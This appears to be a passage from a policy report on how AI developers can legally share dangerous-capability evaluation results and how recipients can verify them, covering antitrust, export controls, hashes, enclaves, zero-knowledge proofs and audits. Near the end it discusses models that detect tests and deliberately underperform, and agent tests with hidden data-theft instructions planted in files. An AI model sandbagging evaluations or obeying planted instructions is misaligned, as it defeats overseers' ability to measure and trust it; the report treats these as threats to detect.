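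These answers are more encouraging for sharing evaluation results than for a joint slowdown. But they were given in speeches, interviews and posts, and no company can safely rely on them to set up a permanent exchange. Woodward said the department was considering guidance, but none appears to have been issued by late November 2026. He may not be in charge of the division when it is, because President Trump has nominated Adam Candeub to lead it. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) noted that the Senate had yet to vote on the nomination.

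Most outside experts seem to want guidance too. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of competition specialists about coordinated slowdowns. Most opposed an exemption, but the most common answer was that guidance would help. One panellist warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the companies' request a ruse, while *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argued that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

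A and B could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They would describe exactly what they planned to exchange, and the department would say whether it currently intended to challenge the plan, though its letter would not stop a customer from suing. A letter would suit a limited exchange of test methods and vulnerabilities better than a law from Congress, which would take longer to write and be harder to correct.

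### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. The complaint accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs want a jury trial, triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

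The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but argue that competitors are not allowed to decide among themselves to compete less because of it, much as the Supreme Court told the engineers.

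The plaintiffs still have to prove that the executives agreed with each other to act, since several executives can publicly agree with an essay without doing so. As subscribers, they must also show that they lost something. Legal 500 described another case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search products would otherwise have existed. The Buist plaintiffs may have similar trouble showing what better chatbot they would have had.

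SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let it separate. That ruling did not decide whether the companies broke the law, and the case appears to be continuing against all four.

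The case concerns pace, not the exchange of test results. But the complaint also cites OpenAI's statement that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. If the case reaches the stage at which each side must produce documents, the plaintiffs could ask for records of those contacts. Companies that exchange results should therefore keep an agenda and minutes for every meeting, have a lawyer present and leave release plans out of the discussion. The agendas and minutes would also help anyone who later investigated a warning.

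### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of an agreement, so the authorities can act on much less than a signed contract. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reported that the acting head of the European Commission's competition department had made this point about pricing algorithms. An exchange of information may be enough for the authorities to act.

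Even a single message between competitors can breach EU competition law. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), which concerned one meeting between Dutch mobile operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that one contact can be enough for a concerted practice. It also presumed that companies that stay in the market use what they learn from competitors. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors extend this to one-way disclosures. If developer A emailed its release date to developer B, B could be liable even if it sent nothing back. B should object clearly, avoid using the information and consider reporting the message to the authorities.

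The Commission has punished technical cooperation that limited how good a product would be. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on systems that clean diesel exhaust, a case separate from Volkswagen's cheating in emissions tests. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed on the size and range of the cleaning-fluid tanks and avoided competing to do better. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tank.

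By the same reasoning, A and B could share a biology test, but they could not agree to limit how strong their safeguards could be, since customers and the public might benefit if they competed on safeguards.

An exchange that restricts competition is still lawful under Article 101(3) if it produces real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. A and B would have to judge for themselves whether their exchange meets these conditions, though they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question. Faster repair of a shared vulnerability is a good argument for the exchange, but it would not justify sending a release date, because B can fix the vulnerability without one. The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules, even if the company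 is Californian, as long as its conduct affects competition in the EU.

### When a finding becomes an export

Export control officials care less about whether A and B compete than about what the information is, where it is going and who will read it.

The American Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The department's control list includes dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the technology required to develop or produce them. A transcript that explains how to produce a listed pathogen can therefore be controlled technology, even if a chatbot wrote it during a safety test. The State Department has separate rules for technical data about military items, including some biological and chemical agents, and its policy is to refuse licences for China.

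A's score of 300 successes in 1,000 attempts contains no instructions for making anything, so it will normally fall outside the controls. The test harness is probably not on the control list either, but A must still check the recipient. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive even ordinary American technology, and added the Beijing AI developer Zhipu to it in January 2025. If C were on the list, A would generally need a licence to send it the private harness.

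The Commerce Department's export controls do not normally apply to information that is already freely available to the public, so A can share a score with B and C by publishing it. But publishing a weapons protocol could also take it outside these controls, while emailing it to one specialist in Hangzhou might need a licence. Compliance with the export rules is therefore poor evidence that a disclosure was safe.

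Under the Commerce Department's rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Lawyers call this a deemed export. US permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreign persons.

If an engineer at A's California office is a Chinese citizen on a work visa and opens a transcript that contains controlled technology, A has exported that technology to China. If B shows the same transcript to a Chinese citizen in Paris, B may have re-exported it. Reading a document on a screen can count as an export, so keeping the 50 hazardous transcripts on an independent host's computers would not solve the problem. Before giving anyone access, A needs to know their nationality and residence status, and must collect this information without breaking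 employment discrimination law.

The EU's dual-use regulation covers electronic transfers of listed technology out of the EU, so B might need a French licence to forward a transcript to C. China also controls exports of dual-use technology, and C may need permission under those rules as well as under the data laws described earlier.

Getting a licence can take weeks or months, which is too long for an urgent warning. A could apply in advance for named recipients, but it would usually be quicker to send a warning that leaves out the dangerous steps. Export officials can demand records and prosecute a company that lies to them, and wilful violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison. But they decide only whether A may export the information, so a licence is not evidence that A's results are true.

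### The White House and the British institute

Governments can also interrupt an exchange without using a published licensing rule. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first letting the UK AI Security Institute test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time the institute had not evaluated an Anthropic model before release. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

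On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

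Mythos 5.1 may be the first model withheld because of this request, but the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic said at the time that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access, which is consistent with that explanation. But Business Standard, carrying Bloomberg's report, noted that Anthropic had not explained why it withheld the model. It also reported that the government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

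The policy changed within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report, dated 11 October, that the administration had dropped the request. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced the next day that the institute would have access to the most powerful models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

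Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quoted him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The request concerned access to models, and nobody reported that the White House had told companies to withhold evaluation results. But an institute that cannot test a model has no results of its own to share, and must rely on what the developer or the American government tells it. A government that can persuade companies to withhold a model could also ask them to withhold their evaluation results.

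The press described a request rather than a formal order and named no legal power behind it, so outsiders have little to challenge. A developer could also use the government as an excuse for hiding a bad result. A sharing agreement should require the sender to tell recipients when a government has asked it to withhold something, and which government, unless the law forbids this.

### Exchanges with Chinese developers

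C is the hardest recipient because commercial and national rivalry both discourage sharing. A may fear that its evaluation data will help C build a stronger product and help China catch up with the United States. C may suspect that a warning from A is meant to slow it down. Amodei's essay gave C some reason for that suspicion by mentioning a wish to widen the American lead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quoted China Daily's reply that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

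Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported in September that the US and Chinese governments would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. A could ask Washington to use that channel to pass a warning to Beijing, which could then inform C. But either government could delay or edit the warning, and a worrying test score may not count as an incident.

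Fear of copying is a more practical obstacle, because C could use A's transcripts for distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A's 1,000 transcripts would add very little to a collection of that size. A's test harness might be more valuable to C.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that cooperation on safety can help rivals manage shared dangers, but can also advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. The paper finds that shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI may be suitable subjects for cooperation.

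Developer A could give developer C an outline of how to run a reliable biology test, which would help C find a danger in its own model without showing C how to make a pathogen. A should share a jailbreak only after fixing the weakness it exploits, since C could otherwise use the jailbreak against A's customers. A should not share full transcripts of successful weapons tasks.

Excluding C from everything also has drawbacks. C would have to discover each danger for itself, and a model released in Hangzhou can help a criminal anywhere. A group of leading American companies that shared useful safety tools only with each other might also face a complaint that it was shutting out competitors. The group should admit members by published criteria, such as their security, and give reasons when it refuses an applicant.

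### What A may send

The table assumes that A has removed personal data and that neither recipient is on the Entity List. It also assumes that B and C compete with A, so the limits on commercial information apply to both.

| What A wants to send | To B in Paris | To C in Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Score and outline of the method | Normally lawful, especially if A publishes them; leave out release plans | Normally lawful on the same terms; publication is the simplest route |
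| Full method and test harness | Probably lawful for safety testing after an export check; a business review letter would help | Possible after a closer export check, but A may reasonably refuse because of copying |
| 950 transcripts without hazardous information | Probably lawful if they reveal nothing about A's commercial plans | Possible after the same checks; a small sample may be enough |
| 50 hazardous transcripts | Only after A has classified them and obtained any licence; check each reader's nationality | A should not send them; a licence is unlikely for controlled material |
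| A warning that a model crossed a danger threshold | Lawful if B decides alone how to respond | Lawful if it contains no controlled detail; A could also ask its government to pass it on |
| A proposal to delay both companies' releases | High risk under American and EU law | High risk under American law, and under EU law if it affects competition there |

A should send the score and the warning before its lawyers review the rest. B and C would then know about the danger in time to test their own models, although they could not yet tell from the score alone whether A had measured it properly.

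## How a recipient can check a result it did not produce

Developer B has now lawfully received developer A's warning that its model succeeded in 300 of 1,000 attempts at biological weapons tasks. B may delay a product because of this number, which comes from a competitor. B can check it in several ways, some requiring almost no resources and others requiring many, but each check provides only part of what B needs to know.

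### Four questions behind one score

The recipient has to find out whether the sender tested the model it names. The sender might have tested an earlier version, or a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. The recipient also has to find out whether the sender ran the test it describes, with the stated tools, number of attempts and scoring rules.

Even if A ran the right test on the right model, its records could be incomplete or altered. Deleting 50 unfavorable transcripts changes a score as effectively as rewriting them, so B must check for both. B must also judge whether the result means what A claims, because even complete and accurate records of a badly designed test are poor evidence.

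Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. For example, A could prove exactly which model took the test even if the test consisted of 1,000 easy questions.

### Why a score needs its test harness

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark is a set of simple games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7 per cent with one test harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

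ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives every company's model the same Standard harness. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long games instead of relying on the model's notes.

The two best scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works on a problem before answering. The full results separate the two effects.

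| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing only the harness changed the score by almost 36 percentage points. The higher score cost less to produce, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Someone who reported only "GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" could truthfully have given any number in the table, from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent.

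OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long game. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in using a harness that raises its models' scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its finding.

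Comparisons between models can mislead just as easily if the models were tested with different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model had used the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

A weak harness could hide a dangerous ability in the same way, although ARC-AGI-3 itself does not test for danger. If A's harness discarded the model's reasoning between steps, the 30 per cent score might badly understate what a determined criminal could achieve. ARC Prize now plans to publish scores from both common and tailored harnesses, because a common harness is better for comparing companies and a tailored one is better for finding out what a model can do. A and B would need both too. B should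 use the common harness to compare A's model with its own, and the tailored result to judge how dangerous A's model might be.

### What joint testing showed about method

The International Network of government AI institutes has run joint tests partly to find out where its members' methods differ. An exercise published in February 2025 tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The next one covered AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the participants cared more about the problems of testing than about the models' scores.

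Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models attempted 158 tasks, which the participants took mostly from seven public datasets and translated from English into eight other languages. Two other models judged the results, and people then checked their judgements. Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity.

The testers had to make many choices that do not show in a headline score. Some datasets used a language model to simulate the agent's tools, but a simulated tool can give a different answer each time. The testers replaced these with fixed tools so that agents working in different languages would face the same conditions. They also had to agree on how much of each tool's code to translate, which was harder than translating the tasks.

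The meaning of "pass" also varied by task. An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it. In other tasks, the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money, and an agent that refused the whole request failed. A model that refused everything would therefore look perfectly safe on the malicious tasks but fail the others. A and B could run identical tests and disagree about the result because only one of them counted refusals as failures.

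The choice of denominator also affects the reported rate. The exercise's pass rate included all tasks, but its rate of disagreement between judge models and people excluded tasks that people could not assess. If 63 of 100 attempts pass and 10 cannot be assessed, the pass rate is 63 per cent of all attempts, or 70 per cent of those that can be assessed.

Automated judges save people from reading thousands of transcripts, but both can make mistakes. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* notes that people and automated judges may reach different conclusions because they interpret a task and its context differently. In a follow-up, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) agreed on the main features of the agent before running 12 routine office tasks, such as onboarding a new employee. B should also agree on these features with A if it wants their scores to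 be comparable.

### Publishing a hash before the test

The easiest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one comma in the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the hash or to make a second file with the same hash. A can publish the hash today and show B the file next month, and B can then recalculate the hash to confirm that A has not changed the file.

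Before the test begins, the developer running it would hash the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the test plan, then send the hashes to the recipient. The plan should include the test items, the marking rules (including the pass mark), the number of attempts and the scoring method. When the recipient later receives the plan, it could check it against the hash to tell whether the developer had changed the pass mark after seeing the results.

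UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a similar practice. The institute writes and approves its methods, and drafts its report, before it gets access to the model. It cannot settle the final prompts and tool settings in advance, because its testers have to tune them on the model. A should therefore publish a second hash, of the finished harness, after tuning and before the first scored attempt. Like UK AISI, it should also tune on different tasks from those it scores, because tuning on the scored tasks would exaggerate the model's ability.

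Hashing takes seconds for a test plan and perhaps minutes for the weights of a large model. But a hash does not show that A ran the plan. A could also publish hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result. A public register that numbered every plan and required A to explain what happened to each would make such selective reporting harder.

A hash may not hide the contents of a short file. A's score can only be a whole number from 0 to 1,000, so B could hash all 1,001 possibilities and find the match. A can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

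### Disclosing the full method

A hash shows that a method has not changed, but B must see the method to know whether it was any good. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues lists most of what A should disclose. UK AISI reports that the International Network's members have also agreed that evaluators should state what they want to find out before they start, choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its likely performance in ordinary use, and check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts. The members have not agreed on how flexible a standard report template should be.

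If A shares its harness and test items, B can check A's description of the test. Both companies run the test on the same open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Suppose A reports that the model succeeds 12 per cent of the time and B gets about the same. B then knows, without access to A's own model, that it understands the test and that the harness works as A described. If B gets 25 per cent, the companies need to find out why their results differ before they argue about anything else.

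Disclosure costs A little computing, but B still has only A's word that it followed the method when it tested its own model.

### Re-running a sample

A recipient can check a developer's reported success rate by repeating some of the attempts. It needs access to the developer's model, test harness, test items and scoring rules. The recipient chooses items at random, runs them under the same conditions and compares its success rate with the developer's.

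B has to compare rates, which requires some statistics, because it should not expect identical transcripts. Models often choose their words partly at random, and even when they don't, small numerical differences can change an answer. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that the calculations depend on the low-level software and on which requests the computer handles together. Once one token (a word or part of a word) changes, everything after it may change too.

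A's 300 successes in 1,000 attempts give a rate of 30 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of that rate, from about 27 to 33 per cent. The interval accounts only for chance, so a recipient cannot use it to detect a poor harness.

Suppose B re-runs 100 attempts and gets 38 successes. The two companies' rates then differ by 8 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 4.8 points. The gap is about 1.65 standard errors, below the 1.96 or so needed for significance at the usual 5 per cent level. If both companies had measured exactly the same thing, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten.

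B should not conclude that A's figure is right. B's own interval runs from about 29 to 48 per cent, so the true rate could be much higher than A reported. With 76 successes in 200 attempts, B's rate would still be 38 per cent, but the gap from A's figure would be statistically significant. With only 100 attempts, B is more likely to catch a large lie than a small one. If the true rate were 50 per cent, B would find a significant gap about 98 per cent of the time.

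These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Suppose A gave its model 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks, and for each task the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. A would then have only 50 independent observations, and its interval would widen to about 17 to 43 per cent. B should ask how many different tasks the 1,000 attempts covered.

Access is usually the main difficulty. B can reach a released model through A's API, but its safeguards may block biology tasks that A ran with them off. B also cannot easily tell which model is behind the API. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a provider could save money by substituting a smaller or compressed model. Statistical tests can compare the API's answers with samples from the real model, but Song cites earlier research in which these tests failed to detect a provider that substituted 20 per cent of the answers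 or fewer.

Running 100 attempts takes about a tenth of the computing used for A's original test, though people may also have to mark the answers. As a guide to timing, UK AISI allowed one to two weeks for quick automated tests, including checking and reporting, and several weeks for its most thorough work.

### Asking a trusted intermediary

Developer A will not give developer B an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, but it might give one to a government institute or a third-party evaluator. The institute or evaluator could rerun the test or examine A's original records, then sign the kind of attestation that McCaslin and colleagues propose.

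UK AISI wants more than API access for this work. It asks for a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and for the ability to switch off other safeguards and fine-tune the model (train it further). It also wants guarantees that the developer will not log the tests, because a developer that kept the questions could prepare its next model for them.

An intermediary can also help check transcripts that A has edited. A may have replaced the contractors' names with codes for good legal reasons, but the edited files no longer match the hashes of the originals. Someone allowed to see both versions has to compare them, and reading all 1,000 pairs would take a long time.

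The intermediary can reduce the work by checking a random sample. Suppose A altered 5 per cent of the transcripts, or 50 of them, which would be enough to turn 350 successes into 300. Suppose also that the intermediary has trusted originals, perhaps because the test software sent it a copy of each attempt at the time, and that comparing the two versions would expose every alteration. If it checks 60 transcripts, the chance that all of them are genuine is about 0.95 to the power of 60, or roughly 5 per cent, so A has about a 95 per cent chance of being caught.

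A sample is much less likely to reveal tampering if A altered fewer transcripts. If A altered only 10, a sample of 60 would miss them all more than half the time, and the intermediary would need to check about 260 to reduce that risk to 5 per cent. The sample must also cover the 50 hazardous transcripts, because if B chose only from the 950 it may read, A could hide every alteration in those 50. The intermediary should draw the sample itself, after A has handed over its edited copies, so that A cannot predict which transcripts will be checked.

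None of this helps if B does not trust the intermediary, or if a government can cut off the intermediary's access, as the British institute's experience in September showed. An intermediary also cannot promise that a model is safe. After about a year of testing, UK AISI thought the science was too immature for independent evaluations to certify models as safe.

### Secure hardware that signs what it ran

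Special hardware can do part of the intermediary's job. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. The hardware can sign a statement identifying exactly which software is running inside. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used an enclave to run safety benchmarks for a developer and an auditor that did not trust each other.

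1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the test items.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates its own encryption keys. The hardware signs a record of both.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then encrypts its model, and the auditor its test, so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
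5. The hardware signs an attestation that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test items. The attestation goes into a public log.

Running the test inside an enclave hides the weights from the auditor and the questions from the developer, so the developer cannot train the model to answer them. Customers can later use a similar enclave to confirm that they are using the tested model. The enclave's signed result is strong evidence of which model took which test, but it does not show whether the test was any good.

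The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit. Because it used ordinary processors, it produced only 1.84 tokens a second, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU) produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the prototype was about 48 times as expensive. Schnabl and colleagues give a lower figure of 21.7 times, which compares an ordinary processor without an enclave to the GPU.

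If each of A's 1,000 attempts used 2,000 tokens, the prototype would take almost 13 days and cost $116, while the GPU would take under three hours and cost $2.40. The model's accuracy on a general knowledge test was also lower with compression, at 51.4 per cent rather than 58.9, though other settings differed too. A developer could exploit this by having the enclave test a weakened copy of its model.

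Newer hardware has removed much of this slowdown. Some GPUs now have their own enclaves. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 chip in which the protection reduced output by 2.9 per cent when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4 per cent when it handled one. The largest models are still harder to protect because they need many GPUs working together.

Everyone who relies on an enclave must trust the company that made its hardware. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, and a stolen signing key could make a false result look genuine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers. This would make a forged result harder to pass off, but a single faulty enclave could still leak the model.

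### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a hardware maker. It lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing secret inputs, such as the model's weights.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to apply this to a whole evaluation. The paper's software converts the model into a long series of arithmetic steps and creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them. The developer runs the test as usual, then makes a proof for each answer that links it to a hash of the weights. The developer bundles the proofs, and anyone with the checking key can confirm that a model with that hash gives those answers to those questions. If B later suspects that A has released a different model, B can ask for a proof of a new answer and compare the hashes.

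A simple bundle also reveals every answer, which would be unacceptable for A's hazardous transcripts. A could add another proof that reveals only the final score, but this would take more computation. The model's general design may still leak.

In 2024, zero-knowledge proofs worked only for small models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described them as infeasible for large ones. Later results suggest this judgement is out of date. The table compares four systems. The figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic built, come from Solberg's description of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the oldest of the four, zkLLM.

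| System | Model tested | Making the proof | Checking it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388.3 seconds | 2.36 seconds | Proves an approximation of the model |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | Does not keep the weights secret |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Not given | Handles 1,024 tokens at a time and normally proves only one |
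| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 450.2 seconds of GPU time | 10.76 seconds | Normally tolerates errors in just under half of the computation |

The times are not directly comparable because the systems prove different things on different equipment. Most of the figures also come from preprints by the people who built the systems.

Solberg's Sable is cheap enough for a real evaluation of an open-weight model. Each proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so proving 1,000 transcripts of that length would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. B could check 60 of the proofs in under 20 minutes. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so A could use Sable for such a model only with an auditor it trusted.

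*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a faster method, in which each proof reveals the calculations along one path through the model, including some of the weights. B could check a proof in about 12 milliseconds but would see a small part of A's model each time.

Proofs also tend to cover a slightly different model from the one customers use. Sable converts the model to whole-number arithmetic so that every step has exactly one correct result. On one collection of text, the converted and ordinary versions of Qwen2.5 agreed on the most likely next token only 86.3 per cent of the time. A would need to run its safety test on the converted version, or show that the two versions were equally dangerous.

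Song's system avoids the conversion by checking random parts of the ordinary computation. But under its default settings, a provider could replace almost half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Stricter settings are available, but they require more samples.

None of these proofs covers grading done by a human. Developer A could prove that its model wrote a particular laboratory protocol, but an expert would still have to judge whether the protocol would work. Tests of agents are also harder to prove because agents use tools outside the model. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports proving an entire run by a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds and checking the proof in 0.28 seconds, which suggests that proofs may eventually cover tools too.

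### Which checks suit B and C

B can first check the hashes and the method, then run the harness on an open-weight model. This would take a few days and might be enough, because B's most urgent decision concerns its own model, and it can run A's test on that model without first verifying A's score. If B wants to rely on the score, it can ask an institute that both companies trust to check a sample of the transcripts, and re-run 100 attempts once A releases the model.

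C has fewer options because it may not trust an American or British institute. Secure hardware doesn't solve this problem, since the main suppliers, including Amazon, AMD, Intel and Nvidia, are American. A zero-knowledge proof would suit C best because C could check it alone, on its own computers. But A would need a system that hides A's weights and can handle long transcripts of dangerous biology tasks, and none of the four systems in the table has yet been shown to do this for a frontier model.

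A and B may find it easier to check C's results than C does to check theirs. Several Chinese developers, including Alibaba, release the weights of many of their models. If C released its model's weights, A and B could download the model and repeat the whole test without C's cooperation.

### What genuine records can still hide

A could pass all of these checks and still mislead B by choosing which results to send. Suppose a model's true success rate is 30 per cent. A runs a test of 100 attempts ten times and reports only the lowest score. That score will average about 23 per cent, even though A has not altered any transcripts. Larger tests reduce this distortion. With 1,000 attempts in each run, the lowest of ten scores would average about 28 per cent.

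But A can still choose a convenient harness, however large the test is. If A tried six settings and reported only the score from the weakest, as someone could have done with Astra's 17.5 per cent, more attempts would make that score more precise but still misleading.

A register of test plans would help if the developer that produced the result had to enter every run, but the developer could experiment privately before registering anything. Secure hardware can stop the developer from practising on the auditor's secret questions, but not on similar ones. Finding unreported runs would require the developer's internal computing records or an employee willing to talk about the runs, which is work for an auditor rather than a rival developer.

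A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. It might refuse a dangerous request that looks like an exam question but help when the same request appears in an ordinary conversation. UK AISI warned that someone might manipulate a system to fail particular tests, and Schnabl and colleagues list models that deliberately underperform among the threats to honest audits. The developer may not know that the model is behaving differently. The hashes, hardware signatures and proofs would all still be valid, because the model really did give those answers.

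A model is less likely to recognize a test that is more realistic. Singapore and South Korea designed their tasks to resemble real deployments, while the earlier joint exercise used simulated tools for safety, which made it less realistic. Developers can also compare test results with what the model does for customers, but that comes too late to warn anyone before release. A little fine-tuning on biology tasks may also bring out an ability that the model did not show when evaluators simply asked. B could try this on C's model if C had published the weights. To try it on A's closed model, B would need access that A is unlikely to give a competitor.

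## Auditing the developers and the exchange

Developer B cannot search developer A's computing records for test runs that A never mentioned, but an auditor can if A gives it access. An audit of whether A tested its model properly does not cover what A told B or what B did with the information, so checking those requires a different audit.

### Two different audits

An audit of a model's evaluation covers only the developer that ran it, A. The auditor checks whether A ran the test it describes, whether the test was sound, and whether the records support the score. An audit of the exchange needs evidence from both A and the developer receiving the results, B. The auditor checks whether A sent the results it held, whether B stored and used them as agreed, and whether B responded.

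A developer can pass one audit and fail the other. A might correctly measure a success rate of 30 per cent but tell B that it was 23 per cent, or it might send B a complete and accurate record of a badly designed test.

Companies have tried several forms of evaluation audit since 2025, but no developer or forum appears to have published an audit of an exchange. The tests below are therefore a proposal. They borrow from financial auditing and assume that A and B have signed terms like those suggested earlier, which specify who may read the results, how they may be used and when they must be deleted.

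### Five tests for an exchange

The auditor starts by tracing a sample of results from source to recipient. It might pick 60 of A's 1,000 attempts at random from the original logs and follow each through the grader's mark, the edited transcript and the file that A sent, to the copy on B's computers. This can reveal attempts that A left out. The auditor then picks 60 transcripts from B's copy and looks for the original log of each, which can reveal attempts that A invented. Financial auditors check invoices against accounts in both directions for the same reason.

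Neither direction will reveal a whole test run that A left out of the logs it showed the auditor. To compare what A sent B with what it held, the auditor needs a list of runs from a source other than A's safety team. The scheduling records of A's computing cluster are a good source, because they should show every job that loaded the model. Suppose they show four runs of the biology test, which had success rates of 30, 34, 41 and 45 per cent, and A sent B only the first. A may have a good reason, such as a fault in the other three runs, but it has to show the auditor evidence of it.

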